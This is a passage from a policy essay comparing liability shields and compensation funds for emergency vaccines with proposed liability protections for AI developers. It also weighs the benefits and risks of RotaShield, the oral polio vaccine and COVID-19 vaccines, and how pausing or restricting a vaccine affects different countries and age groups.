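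The immunity under a PREP declaration covers death, physical and mental injury, fear of injury and damage to property. It applies to design, manufacture, labelling, marketing and use. If a careless technician let live virus into a batch of vaccine, families could not sue under a PREP declaration, though they eventually could under the 1986 law on childhood vaccines.

The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The injured person must show that the company intentionally pursued a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the benefit. A company that merely failed to check its own safety data carefully enough would be protected. The injured person also needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. Even then, a manufacturer whose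 conduct the FDA regulates is generally protected unless the government has taken enforcement action against it.

The PREP Act declaration for COVID-19 took effect in February 2020, and officials have widened and extended it several times. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* describes an amendment that added routine childhood vaccines given by pharmacists, because officials feared that children were missing them. HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended the declaration to 31 December 2029, although the public health emergency had ended in May 2023. According to ASHE's *Certain PREP Act liability protections for COVID-19 countermeasures extended through 2029*, the extension covers all activities under a federal agreement. It also protects pharmacists who give COVID-19 and seasonal flu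 vaccines, whether or not an emergency has been declared.

In June 2026 Kennedy, the health secretary, moved to end a different set of declarations, which had let the FDA authorise COVID-19 products before full approval. Rhoades and Valcarcel (2026) report in *HHS Terminates COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declarations* that those for drugs and vaccines will lapse after a year. Kyrylenko (2026) notes in *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains* that manufacturers' protection from lawsuits remains in place. Manufacturers may therefore keep this emergency protection for years after emergency authorisation ends.

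### The fund for emergency products

People injured by a covered product can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which HRSA runs. They must file within a year of receiving the product, even if symptoms or a diagnosis come later, whereas the ordinary vaccine programme allows three years from the first symptom. Applicants need "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused a serious injury, and such evidence may not exist for a new vaccine.

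The health department decides each claim. An applicant can ask the department to reconsider, but no court can review its decision. The fund covers medical costs and some lost income that insurance and other programmes have not paid, and it also pays a death benefit. It does not cover pain and suffering or lawyers' fees.

Awards under these rules can be very small. HRSA (2025) lists a payment of $30.93 to someone who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after a pandemic flu vaccine in 2009. That may have covered all of the person's uninsured expenses, but it included nothing for the illness itself. Other payments are much larger. The Vaccine Court's *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (2026), a blog post, reports four new awards in the June figures, totalling about $393,000. One was for $370,376, which matches the death benefit for fiscal 2021, so the other three averaged about $7,400.

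The fund was also unprepared for a pandemic. It received 491 claims in its first decade and then more than 13,000, according to *Information on HHS’s Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program* by GAO, Congress's audit office. By June 2024 it had decided only a quarter of them. The table shows figures as of 1 June 2026 from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

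| COVID-19 claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 |
| Still waiting | 6,745 |
| Decided | 7,407 |
| Denied: applicant did not send medical records | 2,944 |
| Denied: filed too late | 2,633 |
| Denied: proof insufficient or no covered injury | 1,457 |
| Denied: product not covered or not specified | 264 |
| Found eligible | 109 |
| Paid so far | 60 |

About 11,000 of the claims concerned vaccines, and the rest concerned other products or were unclear. The fund has found 1.5% of the claims it has decided eligible and has paid 0.8% of them, whereas the ordinary vaccine programme has compensated about half of the petitions it has decided.

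The comparison exaggerates how strictly the emergency fund judges medical evidence, because the fund rejected most claims before considering the evidence. Among claims decided on the evidence, 109 succeeded and 1,457 failed, a success rate of 7%. That is still far below the ordinary programme's rate, but the two groups of claimants differ. The ordinary programme pays lawyers, who have a reason to reject hopeless cases and collect the records for good ones. It also settles many disputed claims. The figures don't show how many people with real vaccine injuries the emergency fund has refused, but more people lost because they missed the deadline than because their evidence was weak. Congress could fix that by extending the deadline.

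### Challenges in court and in Congress

People can still file lawsuits despite the PREP Act, and Winter, Fletcher and Margolis point out in *Vaccine-Related Liability* that companies must go to court to establish their immunity. Companies have usually succeeded. In December 2024 a federal judge relied partly on the Act to dismiss a case in which Texas accused Pfizer of overstating how well its COVID-19 vaccine worked. So the immunity can block some complaints about what a company told the public, as well as complaints about injuries.

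Courts have disagreed about how far the Act's protection extends. In 2024 Vermont's supreme court held that the Act protected a school district whose clinic had vaccinated a six-year-old against his father's wishes. The next year North Carolina's supreme court let a mother pursue a claim under the state constitution after a clinic vaccinated her 14-year-old son without consent, although it agreed that the Act barred her claim for battery. A federal judge in Utah also allowed a participant in an AstraZeneca trial to sue over the company's written promise to pay for research injuries, reasoning that the Act did not cover a breach of contract. The North Carolina and Utah rulings help people with unusual claims, but not someone who fell ill after an ordinary vaccination.

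Reformers have mostly turned to Congress instead. In *Liability for COVID-19 Vaccine Harms*, the law professor Reiss defends protection from lawsuits but considers the emergency fund too harsh. She would move COVID-19 vaccines into the ordinary programme and hire more special masters to handle the cases. Alternatively, she would make the emergency fund more generous or create a new one like the fund for victims of the 11 September attacks, which paid people who had certain medical conditions and met set requirements. As of July 2026, COVID-19 vaccines were still outside the ordinary programme, according to CBS News' *Why the COVID vaccine isn't part of an injury compensation court*.

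Robert Malone, a prominent critic of the vaccines, also objects to this gap. In *Congress Gave Big Pharma Immunity*, Malone (2026) writes that the 1986 law at least offered injured people a fair alternative to suing, and that in 2005 Congress kept the immunity but made the alternative much worse. He and Reiss disagree about a great deal, so their agreement on this point is more telling.

### Was the protection worth its price?

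The case for immunity is that companies may otherwise refuse to make a vaccine when people need it most. The events of 1976 show that this can happen. Reiss adds that most vaccines earn too little to justify the legal risk. COVID-19 turned out to be an exception. Pfizer alone sold more than $70 billion of its vaccine in 2021 and 2022, but no company could have been sure of such sales when it began work. Governments also paid for doses in advance, so nobody can say how many weeks the immunity saved.

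But a government can protect makers and still give injured people a strong remedy. The Swine Flu Act gave companies most of the protection they wanted and left patients with a claim against the government. For COVID-19, Britain similarly promised to cover certain legal costs for the manufacturers and added the disease to an existing fund, which pays £120,000 to people whom a vaccine has left at least 60% disabled. That threshold is harsh, but people can still sue the manufacturer as well. Britain began vaccinating six days before America did, so barring such lawsuits was evidently not essential to a quick start.

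A better fund would also have been affordable. Paying all 11,055 vaccine claims made to the emergency fund at the ordinary programme's recent average of $138,000 would cost about $1.5 billion, or a little over $2 for each of the more than 670 million doses Americans had received by May 2023. More people would apply to a more generous fund, but many of the existing claims would fail under any reasonable standard.

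Reiss argues that generous compensation would also make people more willing to be vaccinated. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how many people know the fund exists. Trust is probably most at risk when officials say serious harms are rare and then reject claims from people with recognised ones, such as the heart inflammation that some COVID-19 vaccines can cause. The government can afford to pay these claims if the harms are as rare as officials say.

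### Proposals to shield AI developers

Some legislators want to give AI companies legal protection even when there is no emergency. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, a U.S. Senate bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect a developer when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI product for a client and the product makes an error.

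To qualify, the developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour and a model card describing how it trained and tested the product. It could withhold trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about known weaknesses, and update its documents within 30 days of discovering an important new one. The bill would not protect reckless or wilful conduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

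Lummis said the RISE Act "doesn’t create blanket immunity for AI" (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). That is true, since a patient could still sue the doctor. The bill resembles the rule that a drug company can meet its duty by warning the prescriber. But a doctor might follow good practice and still miss a tumour because of a hidden flaw in an AI program. If neither the doctor nor the developer was liable, the patient would get nothing, because the bill provides no compensation fund. The FDA also checks what drug warnings say, whereas AI developers would write their own model cards to a standard set largely by their peers.

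The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went much further. It would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety plan and a transparency report (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). A developer could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Critical harms meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, including harm from biological or nuclear weapons that a model had helped someone build.

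OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, also quotes two law professors who opposed it. Anat Lior said the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind. Weil, who wants courts to penalise near misses, objected that developers would get almost total protection in exchange for "a very weak requirement".

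The strangest part of the bill is its threshold, under which a company could escape ordinary liability if its model seriously injured 100 people, but not if it injured 99. A leading developer could probably pay for a $2 billion disaster, so the bill would have removed a financial reason to prevent one, even if, as supporters could argue, no company can pay for a true catastrophe.

SB 3444 was still in committee in April. In July, Illinois enacted a different law that protects whistleblowers and requires large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

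Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later federal proposal, a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. Overriding a state's safety rules can remove duties that an injured person might rely on in court, though it is not the same as immunity. The September Senate draft that Stan described would combine a similar override with a duty of care. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees and none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

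Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-written the June draft, proposed another draft in October, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Her party will control Congress from January, so new limits on liability look less likely than they did in 2025.

### What would the public get in return?

In medicine, the public got something in return for giving up lawsuits, though less under the PREP Act than under the Swine Flu Act. Under the two AI bills, the public would get mainly published documents.

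| Law or bill | When protection applies | Government check on the product | Who compensates the injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine Flu Act (1976) | During one vaccination programme | Federal officials licensed the vaccine and ran the programme | The government, through the courts and without a cap |
| PREP Act, COVID-19 | Under a declaration lasting to the end of 2029 | FDA approval or emergency authorisation | The CICP, within narrow limits |
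| RISE Act (not passed) | Whenever a licensed professional uses the product for a client | None | The professional, if at fault |
| Illinois SB 3444 (not passed) | At any time, for the largest harms only | None required, though a federal agreement was one way to qualify | Nobody, unless someone else was liable |

The published documents have some value. If the RISE Act made developers disclose weaknesses they now keep private, doctors might avoid some errors. But publishing a model card doesn't pay for a patient's care, and legislators could require publication without granting immunity.

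The argument that makers need a shield to keep supplying their products is also weaker for AI. Vaccine makers stopped production in 1976 and left the market in the 1980s, while the leading AI companies are growing very fast without a general shield. Small firms that make medical software may have more trouble buying insurance, so a limited shield for them, combined with a compensation fund, would be easier to defend.

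An AI emergency could still justify something like the Swine Flu Act. Suppose criminals are using a new model to shut down hospitals, and the government asks a developer to release a defensive model before it has finished testing. The developer might reasonably refuse to bear all the risk of a release that officials had requested. The government could examine the model, accept claims from anyone the model injured, and keep the right to recover the money from the developer if it had been negligent. The protection should end on a fixed date, and Congress, rather than the officials who granted it, should decide whether to extend it.

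## Can the same vaccine be right in one country and wrong in another?

Compensation funds and legal shields are meant for vaccines that are worth using. Whether RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine sold in the United States, was worth using depended on where a child lived. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants, who can die of dehydration. In the late 1990s it killed 20 to 40 American children a year and about half a million children worldwide, most of them in poor countries.

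### How American doctors found the danger

The FDA licensed RotaShield, a live oral vaccine for infants, on 31 August 1998. The agency and the maker, Wyeth, already knew that a few infants in the trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. Nearly all infants recover if doctors treat them promptly, but some need surgery. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports 5 cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 among 4,633 who received a placebo, across 27 trials of RotaShield and similar vaccines. Chance could easily explain the difference, since 1 child in 2,000 to 3,000 has an intussusception in the first year of life anyway. Wyeth still listed intussusception on the label as a possible side effect, and the FDA required the company to fund a follow-up study.

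By early June 1999, a national reporting system had received 10 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, compared with 4 after all other vaccines in the previous eight years, according to the CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. Most of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. On 16 July, when there were 15 reports, the CDC asked doctors to stop using the vaccine. In October its advisers withdrew their recommendation and Wyeth took RotaShield off the market.

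Investigators then compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who had not. Three to seven days after a first dose, vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely to develop the condition as unvaccinated ones, though the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 13 to 110. The absolute risk was small because the danger passed quickly. An infant's ordinary chance of intussusception in any five days is about 5 in a million, and 37 times that is about 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000.

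The estimate of absolute risk fell as better data came in. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) reports that the CDC's first figure was 1 in 2,500 to 5,000 infants. The case-control study put the risk between 1 in 4,670 and 1 in 9,474, and a study of health-plan records put it at 1 in 11,073. Researchers found barely any rise in hospital admissions across whole states, and suggested that the vaccine had mostly brought forward cases that would have happened later anyway. But vaccinated children in the health plans had no fewer cases in later weeks, and fewer than 13% of infants had received the vaccine, so state totals could easily hide an increase. An expert panel settled on about 1 in 10,000, which meant the first estimate had overstated the risk by two to four times.

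### A million infants in two countries

Suppose two countries each give RotaShield to a million infants, and it causes intussusception in 1 in 10,000 of them. Each country has 100 extra cases, but the consequences are very different.

The first country is the United States, where rotavirus causes 20 to 40 deaths a year among about 4 million births, or 5 to 10 deaths per million infants. In the second, a poorer country, it kills 1 child in 200, the rate *The rotavirus story* (Smith, 2017) gives for India. The vaccine is assumed to prevent 80% of these deaths in the United States but only half in the poorer country. The lower figure is close to the 49% efficacy that Nelson (2010) reports for a later rotavirus vaccine in Malawi. Peter and Myers put the death rate among intussusception patients at 0.3% in rich countries and as high as 54% in poor ones.

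| Per million infants vaccinated | United States | Country where rotavirus kills 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without the vaccine | 5–10 | 5,000 |
| Deaths prevented | 4–8 | 2,500 |
| Extra cases of intussusception | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths caused | 0.3 | 54 |
| Deaths prevented per death caused | 13–27 | 46 |

Judged by deaths alone, RotaShield was worth using in both countries. The ratios in the last row are fairly close because intussusception is also far deadlier where hospitals are scarce. But far more lives are at stake in the poorer country, where giving up the vaccine would lead to more than 2,400 more deaths per million infants, compared with 4 to 8 in the United States.

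Americans were more concerned about hospital stays than deaths. Rotavirus put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year, so on the same assumptions the vaccine would have prevented about 10,000 hospital stays per million infants while causing 100 cases of bowel obstruction (intussusception). The CDC explains that its advisers rejected the vaccine because intussusception is serious and because they thought doctors could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus by giving children fluids. In VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*, CDC scientist Umesh Parashar said that Americans did not consider the risk acceptable. Many parents would find it harder to forgive an injury from a vaccine than diarrhoea that a hospital could treat. The decision was defensible, but the figures could also have supported using the vaccine.

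### Why poorer countries did not get it

Roger Glass, a rotavirus specialist at the CDC, argued that researchers should still test RotaShield in India. According to Smith, the Indian authorities understood the numerical argument but thought it politically impossible to test a vaccine that the Americans had given up. Any minister who approved it could expect to be accused of giving Indian children a product too dangerous for American children.

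Charles Weijer, a Canadian bioethicist, thought this reasoning was backwards. He called it "imperialistic to transfer this standard of care" to a country where rotavirus killed 1 child in 200. He calculated that even in the worst case RotaShield would cause 2,000 to 3,000 deaths. Rotavirus was killing about 200 times as many. His estimate is roughly what would result if 100 million infants a year received the vaccine, 1 in 10,000 had an intussusception, and a quarter of those died.

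His position was open to reasonable doubt. Nobody knew how common intussusception was in poor countries. Peter and Myers describe a study in New Delhi that found no hospital cases in an area with 48,000 infants. The illness may have been rare there, or parents may not have been taking sick infants to hospital, in which case vaccine injuries would also go untreated and uncounted. Some Indian doctors opposed trials because they thought poor countries would never afford the vaccine, so the children who bore the risk would be helping richer children.

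The replies to Weijer in the *British Medical Journal* dealt with both problems. Walker, Akramuzzaman and Lanata (2001), in *Future of research into rotavirus vaccine*, cited an estimate that vaccination would cost poor countries only $16 to $31 per year of life saved. The estimate optimistically assumed a price of $1 a dose. Ten years later, an Indian company was still only promising that price, for a vaccine that was not yet licensed. In a letter printed with theirs, Irene Pérez-Schael, who studied intestinal diseases, complained that politicians in Latin America did not see that inaction also did harm. She wanted a randomised trial in a country with high mortality, and suspected that the vaccine would cause fewer intussusceptions there than in the United States.

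Later evidence gives her suspicion some support. A study in several African countries found no increase in intussusception in the week after the first dose of one of RotaShield's successors, though it does not show what RotaShield itself would have done.

In February 2000 a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting agreed that it would be unethical not to study rotavirus vaccines in developing countries. But Wyeth had stopped making RotaShield, so no government could choose it, whatever its own calculations showed.

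### What the wait cost

Two new vaccines eventually replaced RotaShield. The FDA licensed Merck's RotaTeq in 2006 and GlaxoSmithKline's Rotarix in 2008. Each company tested its vaccine in more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk as large as RotaShield's, according to the Sentinel Initiative, an FDA programme that monitors the safety of medical products. The trials found no significant increase in risk, but they were too small to rule out a lower risk than RotaShield's. Researchers needed more than seven years of American use to establish that this lower risk existed.

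*Rotavirus Vaccines*, by Glass and Parashar, cites an estimate that vaccinating the 4.5 million babies born in the United States each year prevents about 53,000 hospital stays and causes 45 to 213 cases of intussusception. RotaShield would have caused about 450. At a 2001 workshop summarised by Peter and Myers, the British health official David Salisbury asked what level of risk the United States would have tolerated. The country later gave a partial answer when it accepted vaccination with a risk that might be almost half that of RotaShield, which it had refused.

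Poor countries waited longer for rotavirus vaccines. In 2007 the WHO recommended them only for regions where trials had shown they worked, and in 2009 it extended the recommendation worldwide. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) found that no low-income country had added a rotavirus vaccine to its national programme by July 2011. Price was a major obstacle.

Bhan and Green call the American withdrawal of RotaShield prudent, but write that the failure to test and use it elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths. A toll that high is possible only under generous assumptions. If rotavirus killed 500,000 children a year and the vaccine prevented half of those deaths, vaccinating every child would have saved 250,000 lives a year, or 2.5 million in ten years. The slow spread of its successors suggests that RotaShield would have reached far fewer children. If it had protected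 a quarter of the children at risk during the seven years before RotaTeq, it would have saved about 440,000 lives. If 54% of infants with an intussusception had died, as assumed in the table above, the vaccine would have caused about 9,500 deaths among the same children, or one for every 46 lives it saved.

The current rotavirus vaccines have a clearer record. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* (Clark, Tate and colleagues, 2019) modelled their use in 135 low- and middle-income countries. It estimated that vaccinating the children born in one year would prevent about 74,000 rotavirus deaths and cause 201 deaths from intussusception, or 369 deaths prevented for each one caused. Under the assumption that few children could reach a hospital in time, the ratio was still 168 to 1.

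The same vaccine can also need different rules in different places. To limit the risk of intussusception, the manufacturers of rotavirus vaccines advised against giving a first dose after 15 weeks of age. This limit excludes few infants where parents bring them to clinics on time, but in poor countries many arrive late and would go unvaccinated. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* estimated that dropping the age limits in such countries would save about 47,200 more lives and cause 294 more deaths. The WHO then advised countries with high mortality to drop them. The balance of benefit and risk can also vary with age within one country, so several governments later gave certain COVID-19 vaccines only to older people.

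### A vaccine that spreads

Oral polio vaccine is cheap, and volunteers can give it as drops. Its live, weakened virus produces strong immunity in the gut, and vaccinated children can immunise people who never received a dose by passing the virus on to them. But the vaccine also paralyses about 1 or 2 of every million children immunised for the first time, and occasionally one of their contacts. Where few people are immune, the virus can pass from child to child for months, regain its strength and start an outbreak.

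Whether these risks are worth taking depends on how much polio there is. The disease paralysed more than 20,000 Americans in 1952, so a vaccine that paralysed a handful each year was an easy choice. After 1979 the wild virus no longer spread in the United States, but the vaccine still paralysed about eight people a year. The country began switching to an injected, killed-virus vaccine in 1997 and had stopped using the oral one by 2000.

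Switching from the oral to the injected vaccine would have been a mistake for countries where wild polio still spread. The injected vaccine costs more, requires trained staff, and is less effective at stopping the virus from spreading through the gut. *Population Immunity against Serotype-2 Poliomyelitis Leading up to the Global Withdrawal* reports that 155 countries still used an oral vaccine against all three types of poliovirus in April 2016. That vaccine had helped the global eradication programme cut annual polio cases by more than 99% since 1988.

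### The 2016 switch

By then the type 2 strain in the oral vaccine seemed to do more harm than good. Nobody had found a case of wild type 2 polio since 1999. According to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine and Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral (2015)*, vaccine-derived outbreaks had caused 686 cases of paralysis since 2006, and type 2 caused over 97% of them. In April and May 2016, every country using the oral vaccine switched to a version without type 2. They had to switch together because a country that kept using the old version could have exported the type 2 virus to neighbours whose children were no longer immune to it.

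The switch went badly. *Immunization Against Poliomyelitis and the Challenges to Worldwide Poliomyelitis Eradication* estimates that it prevented 150 to 300 cases of paralysis a year among vaccinated children and their contacts. But type 2 outbreaks spread to 24 countries by September 2020. Health workers fought them with a vaccine containing only live type 2 virus, which started new outbreaks where they vaccinated too few children.

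In 2020 vaccine-derived type 2 virus paralysed 918 children, while wild polio paralysed 140. Before the switch, the old vaccine caused about 220 to 370 cases a year, of which about 70 came from type 2 outbreaks and the rest were other cases that the switch prevented. The comparison is rough, because COVID-19 disrupted vaccination in 2020 and nobody knows how many outbreaks would have happened without the switch.

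An external evaluation called the switch "strategically a failure", according to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* (Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette, 2025). Planners had overestimated how many children were immune to type 2 and had missed ongoing outbreaks. A shortage of injected vaccine also left some countries without it for up to two years. The case for removing type 2 was strong, but it depended on conditions that the planners had not met.

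Since March 2021 health workers have used a new type 2 oral vaccine whose weakened virus is less likely to regain its strength, but poorly run campaigns were still starting new outbreaks in 2024. In October 2025 Wassilak and colleagues listed six countries where type 2 had been spreading for more than a year: Algeria, Chad, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Somalia and Yemen. Wild polio persisted in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where cases had risen from 12 in 2023 to 99 in 2024. The eradication programme still planned to stop using all live polio vaccines eventually, but it was short of money and losing field staff.

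### Who decides for whom?

Nobody hid the danger of either vaccine. RotaShield's label mentioned intussusception from the start, and health officials had known for decades that oral polio vaccine could paralyse. People disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and the right answer depended on the disease, the hospitals and the alternatives in each place. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk (2012)* notes that Americans regularly cite RotaShield as proof that their vaccine monitoring works. The monitoring did work for American children. But the decision by the CDC's advisers, together with Wyeth's decision to stop production, largely settled the matter for India as well, although the advisers had no authority there and did not answer to Indian parents.

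Something similar could happen with AI. A model that gives mostly sound medical advice, with occasional bad mistakes, may be a poor substitute for a doctor in Boston but a great improvement in a district with no doctors. If American officials blocked the model and its developer dropped it everywhere, people in that district would lose a benefit that nobody had weighed. Officials could reduce this danger by publishing their evidence and saying that they judged the model only for their own population, so that other governments could judge it for theirs.

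Separate national decisions make sense only while the harm stays mostly where the product is used. A government that accepted a small chance of an AI-assisted epidemic in return for faster growth would also be accepting that risk for countries that had refused it. For dangers that cross borders, the joint polio vaccine switch is a better model than the separate decisions about rotavirus vaccines. But the switch shows that an agreement can fail even when every country carries it out on time, if nobody has checked where the danger is already spreading.

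## Did pausing COVID-19 vaccines over rare harms do more good than harm?

RotaShield never returned to use after American officials suspended it. In 2021, many governments took a milder step with two COVID-19 vaccines, pausing use of a vaccine for days or weeks while they investigated a rare harm. Most then resumed using it. Because these pauses happened during a pandemic, delaying vaccination could also kill people.

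### The decisions of 2021

Austria stopped using one batch of AstraZeneca's vaccine on 7 March 2021, after a nurse who had received it died of a clotting disorder. Denmark suspended the whole vaccine on 11 March. By 16 March, 17 European Union countries had done the same, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries restarted it the following week. In April, many of them limited it to older people. Denmark stopped using the vaccine altogether on 14 April, when its epidemic was under control and it could get other vaccines. Norway never restarted it either.

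Britain did not pause. On 7 April its vaccine advisers, the JCVI (2021), recommended offering healthy adults under 30 a different vaccine if one was available. A month later they raised the age to 40.

The United States had not authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine, but it was using a similar one from Johnson & Johnson. On 13 April the FDA and the CDC recommended a pause after six clotting cases among about 6.8 million recipients, as reported in Advisory Board's *What the pause in J&J's vaccine could mean for the coronavirus epidemic* (2021). They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

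### Clots with too few platelets

Both vaccines use a harmless adenovirus to carry a gene from the coronavirus into cells. In a few people, the immune system responds by making antibodies that activate platelets. The platelets form clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, and the clotting uses up platelets so fast that the patient can also bleed. German and Norwegian doctors described these antibodies in April 2021. The antibodies resemble those behind a known reaction to heparin, a standard treatment for clots, so doctors who gave heparin risked making the patient worse.

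Regulators nearly missed the problem because they began by counting clots of every kind. By 10 March the EMA had 30 reports of clots among about 5 million vaccine recipients. That did not seem unusual, because roughly 1 adult in 1,000 has a clot in a vein each year, so about 190 in 5 million would have one in any two weeks even without the vaccine. But clots in the brain's veins are very rare, and Germany's vaccine regulator had seven cases among 1.6 million recipients when it expected about one. On 17 March, experts advising the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, still saw no evidence that the vaccine caused clots in general, but they kept investigating brain clots with low platelets.

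The estimated rate then rose. British officials had 79 cases by the end of March, about 4 per million doses. They eventually put the rate at about 15 per million first doses, and about 20 per million in people under 50. Norway found five cases among about 130,000 people, or 1 in 26,000, which helps explain why its policy was stricter than its neighbours'. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) shows that the estimated rate for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine also rose. During the pause the count went from 6 cases to 15 among about 8 million doses, or from 0.9 to 1.9 per million. Among women in their thirties the rate was 11.8 per million. By 2022 the overall rate was 3.2 per million.

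Early estimates of the risk from RotaShield were too high, but those for the paused COVID-19 vaccines were too low. Doctors report some cases late, and they recognise more once they know what to look for. A regulator therefore can't assume that a first estimate is too high.

### Who gained from AstraZeneca's vaccine?

In April 2021 the Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that studies how to explain risk, compared the serious clots the AstraZeneca vaccine caused with the intensive-care admissions it prevented over 16 weeks. The table gives figures from the centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021). The table's low infection rate is 2 new infections a day per 10,000 people, roughly Britain's level in March 2021, and the high rate is 20, roughly the peak of the previous winter.

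| Age | Serious clots caused per 100,000 vaccinated | Intensive-care admissions prevented, low infection rate | Intensive-care admissions prevented, high infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 127.7 |

At the low infection rate, vaccinating people in their twenties caused serious clots slightly more often than it prevented intensive-care admissions. For people in their sixties, it prevented about 70 admissions for every clot. The clot risk comes once, while protection continues, so after about 22 weeks (16 × 1.1/0.8) at the low rate, vaccinating people in their twenties would have prevented as many admissions as it caused clots.

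By the end of April, British infections had fallen to about 0.6 a day per 10,000 people. At that rate, the benefit for people in their thirties falls from 2.7 admissions prevented to 0.8, the same as the estimated number of clots. That estimate was also rising. So raising the age limit to 40 in May was a reasonable response to the new numbers, and it doesn't mean the April advice was wrong.

These figures compare the vaccine with no vaccine, which was often the wrong comparison. The Winton Centre pointed out that someone who can get an equally good vaccine immediately has a reason to choose it, but someone who would have to wait must also consider the risk of catching COVID-19 in the meantime. At the low infection rate, a four-week wait, a quarter of the period in the table, would lead to 0.2 more admissions per 100,000 people in their twenties and prevent 1.1 clots. For people in their fifties,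 it would lead to 2.6 more admissions and prevent 0.4 clots. Since young adults should have waited but older adults should not have, an age limit was better than stopping the vaccine for everyone.

The table leaves out deaths, long COVID, milder hospital cases and the protection of other people, most of which favour vaccination. It also gives a clot and an intensive-care admission equal weight, which is only roughly right, since about a quarter of the first clot patients died, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

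### The American calculation

The CDC made a similar comparison for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine over one month. Per million doses given to women aged 18 to 49, it expected 7 clotting cases, while the vaccine would prevent 56 intensive-care admissions and 6 deaths from COVID-19. Three of the first 15 patients with clotting had died, and at that rate one or two of the 7 would die. Per million doses given to women aged 50 or over, it expected 1 clotting case and 394 fewer deaths from COVID-19.

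Its advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume the vaccine for all adults. The four who voted against wanted a stronger warning for younger women. An age limit would have prevented most of the cases, but health departments were using this single-dose vaccine for people who were hard to reach twice, such as homeless or housebound people.

The answer changed once other vaccines were plentiful. In December 2021 the advisers recommended the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's. In May 2022, after 60 cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted Johnson & Johnson's vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another.

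### Heart inflammation in young men

Pfizer's and Moderna's messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines can cause a different rare harm, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), mostly in young men and usually within a week of the second dose. Most patients recover quickly, although some still had abnormal heart scans months later.

In June 2021 the CDC estimated that, over four months, a million second doses given to boys aged 12 to 17 would cause 56 to 69 cases of myocarditis and prevent 215 hospital stays, 71 intensive-care admissions and 2 deaths from COVID-19. Since most myocarditis cases were mild, the estimate favoured vaccination, though by far less than the figures for older adults did. The FDA added a warning but did not pause the vaccines.

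Several Nordic countries restricted Moderna's vaccine in October 2021 because it seemed to cause more myocarditis than Pfizer's. Sweden stopped giving it to people under 30. As with AstraZeneca's vaccine, these countries could do this with little downside because they had a substitute.

In June 2025 the FDA made both companies add a rate to the label, about 27 cases per million doses among males aged 12 to 24 for the 2023–24 versions. That August it limited the approval of new versions to people over 65 and younger people at higher risk. By then most young people had some immunity from vaccines or infection, so another dose would prevent far fewer severe cases. Even if the vaccine had not changed, a risk worth taking in 2021 could therefore be too high for the benefit in 2025.

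### What a ten-day stop could achieve

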